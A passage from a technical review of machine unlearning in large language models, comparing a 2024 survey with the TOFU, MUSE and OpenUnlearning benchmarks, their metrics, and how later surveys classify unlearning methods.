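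The survey also gives two definitions of memorization, which differ in whether the tester has access to the training data. A training text is extractably memorized if someone without that access can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverably memorized if the model completes the text when given its actual beginning. Neither test can show that a fact is gone, and researchers have recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models.

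Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data. In its simplest form, the tester guesses "yes" if the model's loss on the text is low. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After successful forgetting, the forgotten texts should score like unseen ones.

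### Testing a public model or a specially prepared one

Researchers use one of two set-ups. In the more realistic one, they take a public model as it stands and try to remove something it learned in pre-training. They often don't know which documents the unwanted material came from, and they would have to repeat the pre-training to see how a model without it would behave.

In the other set-up, researchers first fine-tune a model on the material and then make it forget. They know exactly what the model was fine-tuned on, and they can use the model from before fine-tuning as an example of one that doesn't know the material. But the model learned the unwanted material last and may know it unusually well. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that this makes forgetting easier, or at least unrealistic, since in practice a model could have learned the unwanted knowledge at any point in pre-training,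 from sources nobody can list.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues place Eldan and Russinovich in the second group. This seems to be a mistake, because Eldan and Russinovich altered the public model, not the copy they had fine-tuned on the books.

### What the surveyed experiments covered

The models in the surveyed experiments ranged from 11 million to 30 billion weights, and eight of the papers used at least one model with more than a billion. Size matters because larger models tend to memorise more. Forgetting usually reduced performance on the retaining tests by 1% to 5%, and occasionally by up to 20%. Reported runtimes ranged from minutes to more than a day, but the survey warns against comparing them because the hardware, models and forgetting tasks all differed. The number of passes over the data is a fairer measure of computation only when two experiments share the same model, data and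 task.

All the test data was in English, and little of it was sensitive, even in studies whose stated motive was privacy. Researchers had tested almost every method on a single dataset for each target. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that nobody could compare the methods fairly and call for a standard benchmark with shared forgetting requests, models and metrics.

### TOFU and MUSE

The survey cites *TOFU* as evidence that no method fully works, but doesn't discuss it as a possible answer to the survey's own call. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist, the models can't have learned about them anywhere else. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score for word overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98,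 which illustrates how thoroughly a model in this set-up knows the material.

TOFU's main measure avoids the trouble with exact wording. For each question $q$, the truth ratio compares a set $W$ of five wrong answers with a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right one:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents adjust for the length of each answer. If the adjusted probability is 0.6 for "historical fiction" as an author's genre and averages 0.15 for the wrong genres, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still gives the true answer a higher probability. Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio on every question meant to be forgotten, for both the altered model and a reference model that was never trained on those authors. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A low p-value means the altered model is distinguishable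 from the reference, and so hasn't forgotten properly.

None of the four methods tested exceeded the usual threshold of 0.05 when forgetting two authors, even after ten passes over the data. This is a poor result because that task has only 40 questions, and small samples make differences hard to detect. On the larger tasks, some models exceeded the threshold, but they had become unusable, and some wrote gibberish after only two passes.

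Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, moved from invented authors to BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They check six things: whether the model repeats the text, whether it can answer questions about it, whether membership inference can detect it, how much other knowledge survives, and how well the method copes with larger forget sets and with repeated requests. To measure detection they compare the altered model with one trained without the forget set:

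$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

In this benchmark, a low AUC means that the forgotten texts have lower losses than unseen ones. The original news model had an AUC near 0 and the retrained one had 0.47, so the original's score is about −100%. A method can also make the loss on the forgotten articles abnormally high, which also reveals that they were in the training data and makes the score positive.

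Of the eight methods tested on news, four reduced both repetition of the removed articles and correct answers about them to the retrained model's level or below. Two of the four left the model unable to answer any questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. The other two scored 27.3 and 28.3 on those questions, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. Plain gradient ascent, one of the two methods that failed completely on the retained articles, came closest to hiding which articles it had removed, with a leakage score of 5.2%. Performance fell further with larger forget sets and with successive unlearning requests.

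These losses are much larger than the 1% to 5% in the survey. The two sets of figures measure different things, since many of the surveyed papers tested general abilities while Lee, Huang and colleagues asked about closely related text. Still, each method's developers chose the tests that produced the survey's figures.

The field did settle on a few common tests. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that 31% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used TOFU or WMDP. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge that helps in making weapons or launching cyberattacks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed" for language models.

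### Checking the metrics

A shared benchmark helps only if its metrics are sound. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined nine unlearning methods, 16 metrics and three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP) in one software package and released more than 450 models. They then tested 12 of the metrics on models whose training history they knew.

To test faithfulness, the researchers trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on data that included the TOFU authors to be forgotten and 30 on data without them, then measured how well each metric told the two groups apart. To test robustness, they took several hundred models that had been through unlearning, kept those that had forgotten the data according to a metric, and tried to overturn that result in two ways. They quantized the models, which rounds the weights to save memory and adds no new information. They also trained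 the models on the forgotten data again to see whether they relearned it faster than a model that had never been trained on it. In the table, 1 is the best possible score, and for faithfulness 0.5 is chance.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
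| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference, by loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which performed best overall, measures how little of a text the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Exact memorization is essentially Jang and colleagues' memorization accuracy. Both metrics performed better than their reliance on wording would suggest, but Dorna and colleagues compared the metrics on only one benchmark and one model size (a billion weights).

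Membership inference separated the two groups well, but its results often changed after quantization, so a model that passes such a test may fail it once an operator compresses the model for everyday use. Dorna and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. They also left it out when tuning the unlearning methods, because it needs unseen texts of the same kind and a model trained without the forget set, which developers rarely have.

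Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that membership inference barely beat guessing on pre-training data in most of their tests on language models, which are typically trained on each document only once or a few times. It works well in MUSE, but there the researchers had just fine-tuned the model on the articles in question. If a test can't detect a document before unlearning, failing to detect it afterwards is not evidence of forgetting.

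Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting, privacy and usefulness into one score. SimNPO scored highest of the unlearning methods at 0.53, close to the 0.58 of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Plain NPO got 0.15. Gradient ascent with added training on the retain set scored highest for forgetting (0.97) but almost zero for privacy (0.003), because it made the model perform far worse on the forgotten data than a model that had never seen it. The ranking changes considerably depending on how the scores are combined, so it is weak evidence for any one method.

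### Removed knowledge or suppressed answers

Thaker and colleagues are more critical of the benchmarks. When they changed the test questions in ordinary ways, without hacking tricks or access to the model's weights, the model produced supposedly forgotten information or did much worse on what it should have kept. Questions that drew on both forgotten and retained material caused particular trouble, since the usual benchmarks test the two separately.

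They also found that some benchmarks define what to forget only through the test questions, which encourages developers to fit their methods to the test. The survey's separate forgetting test set is meant to expose such fitting. The problem has persisted in tests of models that handle images as well as text. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) list the lack of held-out tests among the main pitfalls of these tests in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, along with reliance on invented facts added by fine-tuning.

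In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the word "unlearning" should be reserved for forgetting that is judged against a retrained model. TOFU's main measure and the privacy test in MUSE fit this definition because both use a retrained reference. WMDP does not fit, and neither does RWKU, which tests whether models can forget real celebrities. According to Yoon and colleagues, these two measure how well a method suppresses knowledge or abilities. Some later papers also run TOFU without its reference model and count wrong answers as success.

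A lower score isn't always better. In the MUSE results, the retrained model scored 33.1 on questions about news articles it had never seen, because some of its answers happened to share words with the correct ones. A model that scores zero is therefore further from real ignorance than one that scores 33. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model trained on unauthorised solutions to maths problems could refuse to repeat any of them and still keep the skill it gained.

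WMDP and RWKU test public models, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues would prefer, but have no retrained model to compare against. TOFU and MUSE have one because retraining only requires repeating a short fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to what a model learned in pre-training.

Some evidence now supports the survey's complaint about English-only testing. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and made Llama 3 forget 20 of its fictional authors in English. With a p-value of 0.1 as the pass mark, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the failure, since bilingual reviewers had approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations. The main results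 come from a single unlearning method, which Lizzo and Heck developed themselves. Failing the test shows that the model differs from one that was never trained on the authors, but not that a Hindi speaker could get the facts out of it.

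## How the survey compares with other surveys of unlearning

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues took their definitions from surveys of machine unlearning written before researchers turned to large language models. The distinction between exact and approximate forgetting comes from Nguyen and colleagues (2022). Xu and colleagues (2023) divided approximate forgetting into a strong form, equivalent to Nguyen and colleagues' definition, and a weak form that covers only the logits. Both surveys assume that the forgetting algorithm can use the full training data, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues dropped this assumption.

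The 2023 survey also offered two measures of what a classifier retains: consistency, which is how far the altered model agrees with a retrained one, and accuracy, which is how often the altered model is right on the retain set. These measures may not suit a model that generates text, so Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest comparing the perplexity of the altered and retrained models. They recommend a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues as further reading on forgetting methods, but they base their own discussion of the right to be forgotten on the GDPR and Google's removal form.

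### Surveys from the same months

Liu and colleagues posted *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* in 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025. In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Tu, Zhu and colleagues describe what appears to be this paper as a review of ways to optimise either the model or its input. Yi Xu posted a short survey of unlearning in both traditional models and language models in April 2024, the same month that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues posted theirs.

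Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compare these two with their own survey. They count six kinds of method in Liu's paper, three in Yi Xu's and ten in theirs. They also count kinds of adversarial tests, which try to bring forgotten knowledge back, and find five in Liu's paper and none in Yi Xu's. They neither compare nor cite the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. Counting its subsections gives 13 kinds of method, more than Li and colleagues count in any survey they compare.

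Li and colleagues also write that no comprehensive survey had yet organised the field systematically, although Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had posted one about a year earlier. The survey by Li and colleagues is broader in one respect, because it includes models that handle images.

### Four ways to organize the field

Later authors built their surveys around other questions. Ren and colleagues (June 2025) sort methods by whether the developer wants to remove knowledge or only suppress its effects. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, sort them by whether the developer intervenes during training, after it, or while the model is in use. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examine which parts of the whole system around a model still hold the information to be forgotten.

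A single method shows how much the choice of question matters. Suppose a developer picks the weights most involved in producing someone's home address and runs gradient ascent on them while freezing the rest.

| Survey | Organizing question | Where selective gradient ascent belongs | What the category leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | Where in the model is the change? | Local weight modification | The training objective and its risks |
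| Ren and colleagues | Is the aim removal or suppression? | Probably removal | Whether the knowledge is really gone |
| Qiu and colleagues | At which phase does the developer intervene? | After training, with separate entries for the objective and the choice of weights | How thorough the forgetting is |
| Xu, Du and colleagues | Which parts of the system still hold the information? | A change to the model's weights, one part among several | How one weight-changing method differs from another |

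The category "local weight modification" indicates that a method leaves most of the model unchanged, but not that the method has no natural stopping point, because Blanco-Justicia and colleagues discuss gradient ascent as a global method.

The same difficulty affects the survey by Li and colleagues, who separate direct fine-tuning from localized changes and rate ten types of method. They rate gradient ascent low for preserving the model's usefulness and "locate-then-unlearn" methods high. Selective gradient ascent fits both types, so a reader could defend either rating. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, class gradient ascent as "data-centric" and localized weight changes as "parameter-centric", so selective gradient ascent would fit both of their classes too.

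Qiu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the training algorithm and the selection of weights as separate choices. They call the two "orthogonal", meaning that a developer can combine any training algorithm with any way of selecting weights. For instance, four training objectives and five ways of choosing weights make 20 possible methods.

Qiu and colleagues give the example of RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text move towards a fixed random direction, and it updates only three layers. Li and colleagues classify it as localized modification, a label that doesn't indicate the use of a random direction. Qiu and colleagues don't direct the example at Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, but it also applies to their survey, which subdivides the global family largely by training objective but defines the local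 family by which weights change.

Sorting by phase also lets Qiu and colleagues separate SISA, which needs a special training procedure, from methods for finished models. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues obscure this difference by listing SISA beside gradient ascent, although someone who downloads a finished model can use gradient ascent but not SISA. SISA also fits awkwardly with their own definition of unlearning, which starts from a model that has already been pre-trained.

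Knowing where and in which phase a method changes a model doesn't tell a reader whether the address is gone. Ren and colleagues take up that question, but they classify methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress it. They also revisit evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave more like suppression, as Hong, Zou and colleagues found for fine-tuning. It therefore takes a recovery test to find out whether a method removed the knowledge.

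Some newer methods are even harder to classify. ULD (unlearning from logit difference) trains an assistant model to reproduce the forget set and to give every token an equal logit on everything else. To answer a question, the system subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's. Suppose the original model gives "Oak" a logit of 5 and "Elm" a logit of 3 as the name of someone's street. With only these two candidates, "Oak" has a probability of 88%. If the assistant gives them logits of 4 and 0, the subtraction leaves 1 and 3, and the probability of "Oak" falls to 12%. On unrelated questions, the assistant's logits are all equal, so subtracting them changes no probabilities.

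Qiu and colleagues place ULD among methods for a model in use, Li and colleagues among those with auxiliary models, and Lizzo and Heck among changes to the architecture. In the 2024 survey's scheme, it would probably count as input/output modification because the original weights stay the same. But unlike a prompt or a simple filter, ULD requires the developer to train and run a second model.

### Information outside the model

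Xu, Du and colleagues reviewed research up to 25 August 2026, when many language models worked inside larger systems. (Two of them work at Huawei, which also funded the 2024 survey.) A customer-service assistant, for example, might combine a language model, a searchable store of documents and a memory of past conversations. Suppose a customer asks the company to erase her address, and the company alters the model's weights until the model no longer produces it. If the assistant once saved a summary of a conversation that mentions the address, it can still look up the address and repeat it. The address could also return to the weights if the company later fine-tunes the model on its conversation logs.

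Xu, Du and colleagues therefore tie a claim of removal to a list of paths by which the information could come back. An evaluation passes only if

$$V_{p,a,h}\le\epsilon_p,\qquad Q_h\ge\eta,\qquad D_h\le\kappa$$

for every path $p$, every test condition $a$ and every time $h$ after the change. $V$ measures how much influence the information still has, $Q$ how useful the system remains, and $D$ how much unrelated behaviour has changed. The evaluator sets the three limits in advance. In the example, the model passes and the conversation memory fails, so the company can't say that it has erased the address. If nobody tests the memory, the claim is unsupported.

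This standard is demanding, and it depends on someone finding all the relevant paths. Some methods in the 2024 survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues may not meet it, such as filters that compare each answer with a stored collection of unwanted responses. If the collection contains the address, the company has made another copy of what it promised to delete.

In a table comparing earlier surveys, Xu, Du and colleagues mark two clear gaps in the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues: the memory and tools of AI agents, and information that several agents share. They mark the same gaps in all five of the other language-model surveys in the table, including the separate surveys led by Ren, Qiu and Li. The gaps are real, but they don't make the 2024 survey weaker than the other five.

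### Age, scale and omissions

Qiu and colleagues list "Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models" among surveys that miss much of the research published after October 2024. This gap was unavoidable because the survey was first posted in April 2024, but the journal's date of 2025 could mislead readers. Qiu and colleagues make the same complaint about a survey by Le-Khac and Truong, which *Artificial Intelligence Review* published in October 2025 in the same volume as "Digital Forgetting".

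Qiu and colleagues' survey is much larger. They review more than 180 papers published since 2021, compare 18 benchmarks, and sort measures of what a model remembers into ten categories. The 22 methods in the 2024 survey aren't directly comparable with the 180 papers, because many of those papers concern tests or attacks. But the older survey doesn't cover whole lines of work that are now common, such as NPO and its variants.

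Lizzo and Heck don't cite the survey, and Tu and colleagues leave it out of their table of representative surveys. Tu and colleagues say that the literature lacks a comprehensive review of the difficulties of deploying unlearning, and they organise their own review around four of these: lost performance, incomplete forgetting, cost, and models whose weights can't be accessed. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' chapter on challenges has sections on all four.

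The two surveys also use the word "exact" differently. In one formula, Tu and colleagues define exact unlearning as zero divergence between the outputs of the altered and retrained models on the forget set. By the definitions that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues adopted, this would be weak forgetting at most, because it doesn't involve the weights. Xu, Du and colleagues keep the older usage, specifying that exactness is "not agreement on a finite prompt set". A company that advertises "exact unlearning" could therefore be promising much less than an applicant would expect.

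### Requests, law and ratings

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider what people might ask a model to forget more carefully than several later surveys do. Qiu and colleagues distinguish two levels of request, texts and entities, and treat biases and abilities as abstract entities. Li and colleagues list forgetting everything about an entity as a direction for future research, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had already made it a separate type of request. They also match the evidence of forgetting to its purpose: membership inference for privacy and copyright, fairness measures for bias, and task benchmarks for a skill the model should lose.

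Blanco-Justicia and colleagues make errors in their legal discussion, but they work through how a person might make a request to be forgotten. Li and colleagues discuss the law in a few sentences and say that both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act mandate a right to be forgotten, though the AI Act contains no such right.

The term "digital forgetting" also lets Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cover ways to avoid the need for unlearning. Developers can redact names, remove duplicate documents (which models memorise more readily), or leave out sources full of private data, as Meta did for Llama 2. They can also train with DP-SGD, which limits how much any single record affects the model. Stronger limits make the model less useful, and in ordinary text it is hard to tell whose record a sentence belongs to. Xu, Du and colleagues add that such training can't replace unlearning because it doesn't fulfil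 later requests to delete something specific.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues rate each method individually, while Li and colleagues rate only types of method and ran no experiments. They rate locate-then-unlearn methods highly for both usefulness and robust forgetting, which looks too generous after Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that randomly chosen weights did as well as carefully chosen ones.

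Lizzo and Heck compare unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark. Their own method, UNLEARN, does best. It passes the forgetting test at every size of forget set and keeps almost all of the model's usefulness. NPO also passes at every size but loses much more usefulness as the forget set grows. However, Lizzo and Heck describe the test as a comparison with the original model, whereas TOFU uses a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. If they had run the test as described, a model that had forgotten nothing would have passed.
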